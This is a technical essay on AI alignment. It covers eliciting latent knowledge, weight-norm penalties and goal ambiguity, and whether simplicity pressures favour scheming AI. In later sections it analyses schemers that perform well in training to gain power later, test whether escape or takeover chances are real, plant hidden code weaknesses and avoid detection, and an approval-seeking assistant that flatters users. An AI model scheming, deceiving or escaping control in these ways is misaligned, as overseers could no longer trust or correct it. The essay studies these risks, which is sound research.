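The honest reporter's complexity may also have an upper bound. If the predictor's knowledge includes only what it uses to make predictions, then specifying how to find that knowledge should take no more bits than describing the relevant part of the predictor, plus some for the human concepts. But this bound grows with the predictor, so the simulator can still be simpler when the predictor is large enough. For example, if the honest reporter has 0.1% of the predictor's complexity and the simulator takes a million bits, the simulator is simpler whenever the predictor exceeds a billion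 bits.

### Penalties on computation

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalizing the time the reporter takes. The simulator has to reason from the video to a belief for every question, while the honest reporter can look up conclusions that the predictor has already reached. Weight norm does not capture this difference in a looped transformer, because running the same weights for more steps does not increase their norm.

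The counterexample is again a large predictor. If the predictor's state has 10 trillion variables, looking up an answer may mean reading many of them, and human-style reasoning about the training examples may be faster. Some inferences, such as decoding an encrypted message, are too hard for any simulator, but they may also be too hard for the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a well-chosen training set could give honesty a lasting advantage in speed.

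Another version also counts the computation that the predictor must do before the reporter can answer. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, whereas the simulator needs the predicted video. But a dishonest reporter can sometimes answer even earlier. If the thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal anything, the predictor may compute what people will believe before it computes what happens.

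They then turn to penalties that exploit the differences between the two reporters more directly:

- An honest reporter works with only one predictor, because it depends on the details of that predictor's state. A penalty could therefore count how many other predictors a reporter works with. A simulator can avoid it by memorizing what the predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers to any other, which takes little extra complexity if the predictor has a short description.
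- A simulator judges each situation separately, so its answers may not fit together across situations. A penalty on inconsistency would make its task harder, but it might learn to produce consistent stories at a cost that still doesn't grow with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight.

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest for further ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* lists the main families with a counterexample for each. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes, since the simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a simulator could pass by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video. Another idea was to penalize reporters that help a second network predict human beliefs, but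 a simulator could pass by scrambling its own workings.

Both counterexamples assume that the simulator starts out so much simpler and faster than the honest reporter that it keeps this advantage even with the extra tricks, but neither gives independent evidence for this. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so for their purposes a counterexample only has to be possible. To predict which reporter a norm penalty would favour in an actual system, a designer needs to know how likely the counterexample is, and they do not estimate this.

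### Proxies that take longer to specify

Simplicity may also favour the intended behaviour. Suppose someone asks a future voice assistant for a story. The assistant could copy one from the internet, or kidnap an author and demand a new one. If no such request appeared in training, both responses fit the data. But instructions for copying a story are much shorter than instructions for a kidnapping, so a preference for simple functions should favour the harmless response.

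This is plausible when the harmful behaviour is an addition, like the trigger that never appears in training, but less plausible when it follows from a short general rule. A program that searches for any effective way to obtain a story may be short, even if the plan it finds would take pages to describe. A program that also respects limits on what it may do has to specify those limits, unless it is simple enough not to search for plans at all. The wording of the request doesn't determine which program is shorter, because the request is the same length whichever response it leads to.

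A similar argument applies to the human simulator, which needs extra weights to reproduce people's mistakes. If a judge tends to misread a certain gauge, for example, the simulator has to represent that habit and the honest reporter does not. When all the training answers are correct, these extra weights don't reduce the loss, so a norm penalty pushes them toward zero.

Two things limit this advantage. The simulator works from the video alone, so it needs no extra weights to be wrong about what the camera misses, and these are the errors that matter most in the vault example. Also, if mistakes get into the training answers, the simulator reproduces them, while the honest reporter has to memorize them as exceptions. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, training could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

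### What decides a given case

As with doors and red things in the maze example, an intended function and its exact proxy often share much of their computation, so which has the lower weight norm depends on what else each needs. In CoinRun, "go to the coin" needs a way to locate coins, while "go right" needs almost nothing more. The honest reporter needs a translation from the predictor's state to human concepts, and the simulator needs a model of human reasoning. The simulator adds less weight norm if the predictor already contains such a model and the reporter can use it, and the honest reporter adds less if the predictor already represents the diamond much as people do.

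Counting conditions gives a first guess at which function needs more weight norm. A proxy usually needs less than the intended function if it drops a condition and more if it adds one. This guess can be wrong because dropping a condition sometimes leaves a function that is harder to compute. For example, if the network has a linear connection whose weights don't count toward the norm, a function that outputs 0 for negative inputs and x otherwise needs more norm than y = x, even though it ignores all differences among negative inputs.

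In CoinRun, researchers could measure the norms instead of guessing. They could train one agent with the coin always at the end and another with the coin in random places, applying the same weight decay to both. They could then reduce each network's weight norm as far as possible while it still plays the original levels equally well and keeps its own behaviour when the coin moves. Each result would be an upper bound on the minimum norm that function needs, so even a large difference would only suggest a ranking. It would still be evidence about norm and not just about which function training happened to find.

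## Why a cost for functions is not a cost for goals

The CoinRun measurement would compare two functions from screen images to moves. It would not show what the agent aims at, since an agent may run to the coin for the coin's own sake or because it expects something else to follow. Hubinger and colleagues similarly distinguish a network's mesa-objective from its behavioural objective. The mesa-objective is the criterion the network uses in its own search, and it depends only on the network's internal workings. The behavioural objective is the reward function an observer would infer from the network's behaviour by perfect inverse reinforcement learning. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, although it doesn't search for anything.

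R(f) could rank goals only if each function had a single cost and corresponded to a single goal, and each goal led to a single function. None of these conditions holds in general.

### The cost depends on the inputs

Jacot's cost R(f) depends on a chosen set of inputs. Adding inputs to the set cannot lower the cost, because weights that match f on the larger set also match it on the smaller one. But adding inputs can raise the cost of one function and leave another's unchanged. The formula for networks with one hidden layer shows this for the three functions that fit training data where the output equals the input for inputs between 0 and 10.

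| Function | R(f) on 0 to 10 | R(f) on −10 to 10 | R(f) on all numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Absolute value of x | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x if positive, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three functions require the same weight norm on the training range. Adding the inputs from −10 to 0 raises the norm only for the absolute value. The norm for y = x doesn't rise because the network's output can be flat below −10. Over all real numbers, y = x again requires the same norm as the absolute value.

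A goal doesn't determine which set of inputs to use. "Reach the door" applies to the training mazes, the mazes the agent will meet later, and mazes that will never be built. The natural choice is the inputs the system will meet in use, but designers seldom know these in advance, and two designers who expect different uses may get different rankings.

### Several goals behind one function

Suppose one question-answering assistant values honesty, while another values approval and believes that honesty always earns it. If nothing can change that belief, both give the honest answer to every possible question. They therefore compute the same function and have the same R(f) on any set of inputs and in any architecture, so comparing R(f) cannot favour either goal.

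This requires that no input can change the second assistant's belief. Suppose the assistant does learn from the conversation, and a user makes it clear that they only want praise for their business plan. If the plan is bad, the assistant that values approval praises it anyway, while the honest one does not. The two assistants therefore compute different functions, which may have different costs, but they agree on every training example if no training conversation contained such a message.

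Hubinger and colleagues give the similar case of a cleaning robot that aims to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence and mistakenly believes that the dirt it removes is completely destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that this belief is false. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward in the training data shows that it comes from the lamp, but training that scores only the agents' outputs cannot distinguish the two agents.

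Anyone who monitors a deployed system faces the same problem. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) points out that an agent may help another out of altruism, to get a favour in return or to build a coalition.

### Several functions from one goal

A goal produces behaviour only together with beliefs and abilities. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show how much the beliefs can matter, even for an AI that has learned exactly what its actions do in training. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments to maximise the chance of a good outcome. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and they give two models of how it does so. The models make identical predictions for the training patients. In both models, 60% of these patients do well on treatment 1 and 40% on treatment 0.

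The AI then meets patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under the first model, 80% of these patients would do well on treatment 1 and 20% on treatment 0. Under the second, 40% would do well on treatment 1 and 80% on treatment 0. Two AIs with the same goal and training record would therefore make opposite choices if they used different models. They would compute different functions, which need not require the same weight norm.

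Behaviour in training narrows the possibilities. Bellot and colleagues derive bounds on how much better an AI could believe one choice is than another. In this example, the AI could believe that treatment 1's advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so an observer cannot rule out either choice. The bounds are more likely to exclude a choice when the new conditions were already common in training.

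Differences in ability have a similar effect. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a grid. The model chose an optimal move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls, although its task stayed the same. A better planner with the same goal would compute a different function.

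Some grids contained a key that had no use. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The model may have been attracted to keys, expected a door, or planned badly. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) splits an agent's decisions into beliefs, preferences and a mechanism that turns them into actions, because different failures can produce similar behaviour.

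### The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a result about this ambiguity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wanted to know whether an AI could infer what people want from what they do, but the argument applies to any agent.

A policy π specifies the agent's action in every state. A reward function r assigns a number to each action in each state. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill and biases. The pair (p, r) is compatible with the agent's behaviour if p(r) = π.

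For any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that returns π when given that reward function. One example is the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The observer in this argument already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer doesn't help identify its reward function.

A preference for simple explanations might seem to exclude such contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and they construct three degenerate pairs from π:

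- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner ignores it and returns π.
- The reward is 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for the action that π takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

For the honest assistant, the first pair describes a system that values nothing and tells the truth out of habit. The second describes a system that values each answer it gives. The third describes a system that dislikes each of those answers and always does what it dislikes most.

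Any compatible pair contains a program for π, because applying p to r produces π. A few extra instructions turn that program into any of the three degenerate pairs. If the simplest compatible pair takes a million bits and those instructions take 200, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits, so the reasonable pair can be at most 200 bits simpler than a degenerate one. This assumes a programming language in which the instructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

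A similar trick works on the reasonable pair. Let −p be the planner that, given any reward function, returns the policy p would return for its negative. Applying −p to −r then gives p(r), which is π again. The two sign changes take only a few instructions, so simplicity barely distinguishes an agent that pursues a reward from one that pursues the opposite and plans in reverse.

The claim that the reasonable pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that a reasonable account of a person has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that people even disagree with their own earlier answers, so any account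 contains choices that the behaviour does not determine.

This shows that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that a much shorter program could generate the behaviour. If the behaviour does come from a planner working on a reward, the shortest program for π may generate it from that pair. Programs for the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they have to include π. A strict preference for the shortest program would pick the reasonable pair, but by so little that a different programming language could reverse the choice.

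R(f) depends only on the policy, so it is the same for every compatible pair of planner and reward function, whereas program length differs a little between pairs. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because a reward of zero is the simplest possible reward function, and picking the highest immediate reward is about the simplest possible planner.

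### What extra assumptions can do

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what agents tend to value or how they tend to err. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tested some of these assumptions in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), using simulated agents that moved around grids. Many of the agents had biases such as short-sightedness. The researchers trained one neural network to stand in for the planner and inferred the rewards at the same time.

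They first assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar grids. That is not enough to infer the reward, because an agent that minimizes −r also plans in the same way everywhere. They then assumed that the agent is close to optimal, so they first trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent. Acting on the inferred rewards then earned 86.4% of the maximum on average, compared with 2.6% without that initial training.

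A penalty on the planner network's squared weights, applied throughout, did not make up for the missing assumption. The penalty was weak, however, and a stronger one might have had a different effect.

Assuming that a trained network is competent rules out an agent that wants to avoid doors and plans in reverse, but not one that heads for red things, which is just as competent in every training maze. Accounting for the learning algorithm's bias toward some reward functions may not change much either. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its analysis stays largely the same when the algorithm is unlikely to produce certain reward functions.

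### Looking inside the system

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider an observer who can read the agent's algorithm. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls.

She may want the money and think, based on the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. These aims are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call, through different algorithms. The first algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half.

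Reading the algorithm settles the matter only if its variables mean what their names suggest. A neural network's units have no names, so researchers have to work out what they represent. Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small models that extract a given piece of information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. The network's actions were broadly consistent with this information.

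A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses the information to choose its actions, as *The belief-action gap in language model agents* cautions. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), many ways of assigning beliefs and goals to a system might also predict its behavior equally well in the situations that matter, and there may be no fact about which one is correct.

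### Two definitions of a goal's cost

A designer could still define a goal's cost as the smallest R(f) among all policies that achieve the goal to a required standard. Alternatively, the designer could keep an existing network fixed and count only the extra norm needed to make it pursue the goal.

A greenhouse controller shows how these work. It is a linear network with two layers, for which the smallest weight norm is twice the sum of the singular values. It could have either of two goals:

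- Warmth requires the heater setting to be 3 times the temperature shortfall, which is never zero.
- Growth requires the water setting to equal a dryness reading. On one day in ten the light is unusual, and the blind setting must then also be 4 times a light reading. On other days the light reading is zero.

If the settings must be right on 90% of days, growth needs only the water rule, which has a norm of 2 × 1 = 2, and warmth needs its full rule, which has a norm of 2 × 3 = 6. If the settings must be right every day, growth needs both of its rules, which have a total norm of 2 × (1 + 4) = 10. Warmth's norm is still 6, so warmth now has the lower norm.

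Now suppose the controller already has hidden units that compute twice the dryness reading and eight times the light reading, because another task uses them. It has no unit that tracks temperature. Growth then needs two new output weights of 1/2 each, which add 0.5 to the norm. Warmth needs a new unit with an incoming and an outgoing weight of √3, which adds 6.

| Goal | From scratch, right on 90% of days | From scratch, right every day | Added to the existing network, right every day |
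|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Growth | 2 | 10 | 0.5 |

For a controller that has to be right every day, warmth has the lower cost by the first definition and growth by the second.

The first definition gives a lower bound on the weight norm of any network that achieves the goal to that standard, but a network at the bound need not have the goal. For example, the assistant that values approval could have the lowest-norm policy that meets the standard for honesty. The bound also depends on where the designer checks the standard. In the training mazes, every policy reaches exactly as many doors as red things, so if the designer checks only those mazes, the bound is the same for both goals at any standard.

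The second definition is closer to what happens when training adds a new behaviour to a network that other tasks keep fixed. Jacot uses a related quantity, the norm needed to compute a function from features that earlier layers have already computed. In a minimum-norm network, R(f) is the sum of this norm and the norm needed to compute the features. The second definition leaves out the norm for the features because the network has them anyway. Under this definition, the norm a goal requires therefore differs between networks, and it can change if training stops maintaining those features or reshapes them to suit the goal.

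It also requires a boundary between the goal and everything else, which brings back the problem of separating planners from rewards. In the degenerate pair with zero reward, the planner alone produces the behavior, so there is no goal to install. A designer who draws the boundary there would conclude that the goal adds nothing to the weight norm.

### What the penalty still favours

Among all the weights that compute a given function, the penalty favours those with the smallest norm. When two goals produce the same function, it can favour one over the other only if that goal's weights have a smaller norm.

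Suppose, using invented figures, that the knowledge both assistants need takes a norm of 500. A direct link from judging an answer true to giving it adds 5. The route through approval adds 20, because the network has to represent approval and the belief that honesty earns it. The penalty then favours the direct link, 505 to 520. But if other tasks already make the network rank its answers by expected approval, connecting honesty to that ranking might add only 2, and the penalty would then favour the route through approval. The penalty can therefore favour either motive behind the same answers, depending on what else the network has to compute.

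Sometimes the intended objective and the proxy are two descriptions of the same weights. Suppose a hidden unit responds to how honest an answer is, with weight w, and passes its value to the score for choosing that answer, with weight v. One observer may call the unit "honesty" and say that the network values honesty. Another may call it "expected approval" and read w as the belief that honesty earns approval and v as the value placed on approval. If the product of w and v has to be 1, the smallest norm is 2 under either description, so the penalty can't favor one objective over the other.

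The descriptions are no longer equivalent if the unit also responds to flattery. The network then scores flattering answers differently, so it computes a different function. If a second unit cancels that effect before it reaches the score, the function stays the same, but the extra connections add to the norm, and the penalty pushes their weights towards zero.

The weights with the lowest norm may also contain no goal. If a fixed habit of giving true answers needs a smaller norm than any search through possible answers, the penalty favours the habit over both motives. Hubinger and colleagues count weight regularization as a way of selecting on a network's internal structure, but they describe such selection as usually very coarse. Weight norm is computed from the squares of all the weights, with no distinction between those that carry a motive and the rest.

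## What an intended goal costs once the network has the concepts

Arguments in AI alignment about which goals are simple mostly concern how many extra bits or parameters (weights) a goal takes in a network that already has much of the machinery it needs. They use these measures because a goal has no representation cost R(f) of its own. Much of the debate is about scheming, in which an AI performs well in training to gain power later. A scheming network is an extreme kind of exact proxy, and it departs from the intended function when it finds a good opportunity.

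### A free choice of goals

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, divides a trained network into three parts: a world model that holds its knowledge, an optimization procedure that finds ways to reach a goal, and the goal itself. Hubinger doubts that real networks divide so neatly, but uses this division to compare goals. He assumes that training is so varied and difficult that a network can do well only if it fully understands what its designers want. Networks with different goals then need the same world model and essentially the same optimization procedure. If a network's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its three parts, these networks differ in complexity only because their goals do.

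Hubinger compares the simplest goal available to each of these networks:

- An internally aligned network contains the designers' objective as its own goal, so the goal is as complex as the objective.
- A corrigibly aligned network aims at something it has to look up, such as whatever its designers want. Its goal only has to identify the right thing to look up, but that can be hard. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees usually follows its mother, but sometimes it follows a person.
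- A scheming network can have almost any long-term goal, since nearly all of them give it a reason to do well in training and gain power later. Its goal can therefore be the simplest long-term goal there is.

The first two goals become more complex as the designers' objective does, but the scheming goal does not. If that objective is complicated enough, the scheming goal is therefore the simplest. Hubinger considers the size of the gap in complexity unknown and thinks it matters a great deal. Designers might overcome a gap of 10 bits with a modest change to training, but a gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different method.

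### What every candidate already represents

In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes two meanings of "simple" that people in this debate often confuse. One is how short the code would be if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, which depends on the language chosen. The other is how few parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses the second, because training has to allocate parameters, and an algorithm that uses fewer leaves more for other purposes, which could improve performance.

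Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a concept like honesty takes. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them for concepts about as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters. A goal that took a single parameter would use at most about 999,999 fewer, or about a millionth of the network's parameters.

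The figure is an average, so it limits how many parameters honesty needs only if honesty is no more complex than the other concepts in the group. If honesty needed a hundred times the average, it would use 100 million parameters, which is still only 0.01% of the network. Networks may also use the same parameters for many concepts. More parameters would then help represent honesty, but leaving honesty out would free fewer of them.

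If training rewards honest answers, even a scheming network has to represent the concept of honesty in order to give them. The network needs that concept whether its objective is the intended one or a proxy, so the relevant comparison is between the extra parameters each objective needs to make its concept guide behaviour. Carlsmith's example is pleasure and wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may take more parameters to represent, but it isn't obvious that a mind that already has both concepts needs more parameters to pursue wabi-sabi than to pursue pleasure.

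Under Hubinger's argument, however, a schemer need not store a description of the designers' objective in its weights. It can work out what training rewards each time it processes an input, keeping the result only in its activations, the temporary values of its units. In the extreme case, the network's world model is little more than the laws of physics, and the network calculates everything about people from them. Such a network stores no concept of honesty for a goal to use, so an honest goal would have to specify honesty in full.

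Present language models seem far from that extreme. Carlsmith notes that GPT-4, for example, seems to represent very many human concepts. A goal can also use a result that exists only in the activations, if it appears in the same place each time. The intended goal needs a full description of its own only if the network neither stores the concept nor computes it somewhere predictable.

### The cost of pointing

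Writers on this subject often describe a goal as a pointer, an instruction to pursue whatever lies at a certain place in the world model. Pointing at a complicated concept might take no more information than pointing at a simple one. Carlsmith describes one way it could take more. If the network keeps its concepts in a numbered list with the simplest first, pleasure might be at position 15 and wabi-sabi at position 125,355. Writing the first number takes 4 bits, and the second takes 17. Carlsmith doubts that this example should count for much, since it depends on a made-up way of storing concepts.

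A schemer would still have an advantage, because more than one long-term goal would suit it. Suppose the intended goal is at position 12,634 and some suitable long-term goal is among the first hundred. Specifying the long-term goal's position would take at most 7 bits, compared with 14 for the intended goal.

Carlsmith puts an upper bound on this advantage by supposing that the network has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. Each concept can then have its own 50-bit label. If the network's labels are reasonably efficient, the intended goal's label has about average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then the intended goal needs at most about 50 more parameters than the simplest alternative. In a trillion-parameter network, that is one parameter in every 20 billion. The theorem that links weight norm to program length is also far too imprecise to resolve a difference of 50 bits.

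The number of concepts hardly affects this estimate. With the 10,000 concepts of the earlier calculation, a label takes 14 bits instead of 50. The assumption that the intended goal is a single item on the list matters more. A network with a trillion parameters cannot store a million billion concepts separately, so most items must be combinations of others. A goal such as "be honest, but keep confidences and write fiction when asked" may not be on the list. If it combined 20 concepts from a list of 10,000, naming them would take about 270 bits, and describing how they fit together would take more. The total could easily reach thousands of bits, but even 10,000 parameters would be only one part in 100 million of the network.

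### From parameters to weight norm

A weight norm depends on the sizes of the parameters, not just their number. Fifty weights of 0.01 add 0.005 to the squared norm, while a single weight of 3 adds 9.

Inside a network, a pointer could simply be a set of read-out weights, which connect the units that represent a concept to the score for an action. Suppose the presence of the concept changes the activations in one layer by a pattern of length s, where s² is the sum of the squared changes. The smallest read-out weights that raise the score by 1 are proportional to the pattern, and their squares add up to

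1/s².

If the concept changes one unit by 2, a read-out weight of 1/2 is enough to change the output by 1, and the square of that weight is 1/4. If the concept changes four units by 1 each, four weights of 1/4 are enough. Their squares also add up to 1/4, so the norm is the same with four times as many parameters.

The formula does not include the concept's complexity, so a concept that took a million parameters to build needs the same read-out norm as one that took 20, if their patterns are equally strong. This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of a real network. It assumes that the concept always produces the same pattern and that all the other weights stay fixed. If the other weights can change, strengthening the pattern itself may increase the norm less, so the true added norm may be below 1/s².

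Picking out one concept precisely takes a larger weight norm when another concept is similar to it. Suppose the patterns for honesty and expected approval both have length 1, with a cosine of 0.9 between them. A read-out that gives 1 for honesty and 0 for approval can use only the part of the honesty pattern that is perpendicular to the approval pattern. The squared length of that part is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the read-out needs a squared norm of at least 1/0.19, or about 5.3.

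If honesty and approval always occur together in training, the network doesn't need to separate them. The lowest-norm read-out then responds equally to both patterns, and its norm is 0.26, a twentieth of the norm needed to separate them. The penalty therefore favours a mixed goal over a purely honest one, however simple the concept of honesty is, just as it favoured a mixture of the two features in the linear classifier.

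### Which concepts a network represents strongly

If pointing adds a weight-norm penalty of about 1/s², the intended goal has an advantage when the network represents that goal's concepts strongly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied what makes a representation strong. They trained a network with four hidden layers to report two features of a string of bits through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of a single bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The features were statistically independent, and the network learned to report both perfectly on new strings.

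In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variation in the network's last hidden layer each feature explained. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one only about 5%, although the network used both in the same way.

If the total variation is 1 and each feature is a single pattern of strength +s or −s, these shares give an s² of 0.5 for the easy feature and 0.05 for the hard one, so the read-out norms are 2 and 20. Lampinen and colleagues also pushed the activations of one trained network along each feature's pattern until its answers flipped. The hard feature needed a smaller push, as one would expect if the network applies larger weights to the weaker signal.

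Part of the gap comes from the order of learning, since networks usually learn easy features first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but the easy feature still dominated. Networks can also compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the activity over more patterns. Counting every pattern that depended on the four relevant bits closed the gap in networks that had learned the hard feature first. But patterns that don't vary with the final answer don't, on average, help a weight that reads that answer.

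How often a feature occurs also affects how strongly the network represents it. Features present in 10% of training examples had weaker representations than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) report that these biases generally persist when training includes weight decay.

The easiest feature to learn did not always have the strongest representation. In image networks without skip connections, colour was easiest to learn and had the strongest representation in a late layer. ResNets also learned colour fastest, but they represented shape more strongly when each picture showed a single object. When each picture showed three objects and each feature had only two categories, they represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

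In the closest experiment to pointing a goal at an existing concept, Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the trained networks' activations to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. They then tested the classifiers on data where only one of the features predicted the label. The classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature when both had been highly predictive in training, and about equally on the two when both had been weak predictors.

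The read-out calculation gives the same pattern. If both features are always right, each contributes to the minimum-norm read-out's score in proportion to its squared strength, s², so the easy feature supplies 0.5/0.55, or 91%, of the score. If both are often wrong, the loss itself determines the best weights, as it does for noisy features in a linear classifier, and feature strength matters much less.

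A concept's complexity can therefore affect how much weight norm a network needs to point at it, because networks tend to represent complicated concepts more weakly. In this experiment the effect was a factor of about ten. It could favour approval over honesty if approval is easier to compute, or honesty over approval if honesty comes up more often in training. Researchers would have to measure which of these holds in a large language model.

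### The extra reasoning that scheming takes

Carlsmith lists things that a schemer has to do and a network with the intended goal does not. The schemer has to conclude that doing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether an opportunity to escape or take over is real or a trap. If it also works against its developers in the meantime, for example by putting hidden weaknesses into code, it has to avoid getting caught.

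Hubinger treats this reasoning as extra time rather than extra complexity, because the schemer needs more computation but not a longer description. Carlsmith uses rough figures to compare this extra time with the parameters saved by the schemer's simpler goal. If a network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and deciding to do well in training takes at least ten of them, scheming uses about 0.1% of the available time. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters, even if each concept takes a million parameters. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs this saving. Both differences are so small that other details of training, such as when it stops, could easily matter more.

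The extra reasoning doesn't necessarily add to the norm of a looped transformer, because it reuses its weights. But in an ordinary feedforward network, each layer has its own weights. Carlsmith's network runs 10,000 steps over 1,000 layers, so ten steps take up one layer, which has a billion weights on average. If the reasoning needed only one in 10,000 of that layer's weights, it would still use 100,000, compared with the 50 that a simpler pointer might save.

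The network may already be able to do most of this reasoning, though. A network that can plan a long software project can already work backwards from a distant aim to what it should do now. A schemer could reuse that ability and would only have to connect it to its hidden goal.

Suppose a schemer's hidden goal uses a strongly represented concept with a read-out norm of 2, and the intended goal uses a weakly represented one with a read-out norm of 20. The schemer then has the lower total norm as long as its extra reasoning adds less than 18. If the network represents both concepts equally strongly, the read-out norms are equal, so any extra weights the schemer needs give the intended goal the lower total norm.

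### Whether weight decay would remove a hidden goal

A schemer that performs perfectly in training gets the same loss whatever its hidden goal is, so the loss doesn't push training to change that goal. Hubinger notes an exception for regularization, which includes weight decay. If a network secretly aims to make as many paperclips as possible, but a goal of making staples would need smaller weights, weight decay favours a gradual change from paperclips to staples.

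The same pressure might remove the hidden goal. A schemer's hidden goal leads it to aim to do well in training, and that aim leads it to behave well. A network that pursued good performance for its own sake could do without the hidden goal and the weights that encode it. Carlsmith mentions a similar possibility. If a schemer stores the conclusion that it should do well in training, so that it doesn't have to work this out each time, training might fix that conclusion in place and discard the goal that led to it.

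The effect of the weight penalty depends on how the network is wired, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the aim of doing well in training must have strength 1. It can draw on a signal of size 1 from the hidden goal and a signal of size 2 that doesn't depend on that goal. If one weight reads each signal, the minimum-norm solution uses both, as in the two-feature classifier. The hidden goal still supplies a fifth of the total strength, so the penalty reduces its contribution but doesn't eliminate it.

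Now suppose each signal passes through its own hidden unit, with one weight in and one weight out. The hidden goal alone then needs a norm of 2, the other signal alone needs a norm of 1, and mixtures fall in between. The minimum-norm solution therefore uses only the other signal.

Both versions assume that the second signal already exists. If the schemer instead derives its good behaviour from the hidden goal each time, there is no such signal. Shrinking the hidden goal's weights then makes the behaviour worse, and the loss pushes those weights back up. Training would first have to build a pointer to its own objective, and that pointer might need more norm than a very simple hidden goal.

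The change could also be slow. With a step size of 0.0001 and a weight decay strength of 0.1, weight decay shrinks a weight by one part in 100,000 at each step. Even without any push from the loss to maintain it, a weight would take about 69,000 steps to halve and would lose only 5% of its size in 5,000 steps.

If the hidden goal disappears, the network ends up pursuing the training objective, which is not always what the designers intended. If training rewards answers that merely look right, the network would still aim to give answers that look right. The drift would also weaken the motive for scheming. Carlsmith points out that an AI that expects training to keep simplifying its goal may gain nothing by pretending, because the goal won't survive anyway.

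### How much the number of possible goals matters

The number of functions or goals of a given kind is a poor guide to how often training finds one. Many goals could lead to scheming, and relatively few would make a network behave well for the intended reasons. Some writers infer from this alone that training will probably produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly all the functions that answer those 992 correctly fail on most of the others, but the network still learned to answer new problems.

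Carlsmith answers by comparing the problem to guessing where Bob will eat. If a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know nothing about Bob's tastes, it is reasonable to give a substantial probability to his choosing a Chinese restaurant. Evidence about his tastes would quickly outweigh the count, and Carlsmith agrees that evidence about what training favours would do the same.

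In Hubinger's comparison of the simplest goals, the number of goals matters because having more alternatives makes it likelier that one has a low read-out norm. Suppose read-out norms are spread evenly between 1 and 21. A single intended goal then has an expected norm of 11, while the lowest of a thousand alternatives has an expected norm of about 1.02. But however many alternatives there are, the reduction in norm from choosing one over the intended goal can't exceed the intended goal's own read-out norm. If the network represents the intended concept strongly enough to read it at a norm of 2, no other goal can lower the norm by more than 2.

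Belrose and Pope also object that arguments from simplicity are often circular. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely things short descriptions, calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely. Weight norm avoids this problem because researchers can compute it without knowing what training tends to produce. They would still have to test whether training favours a lower norm.

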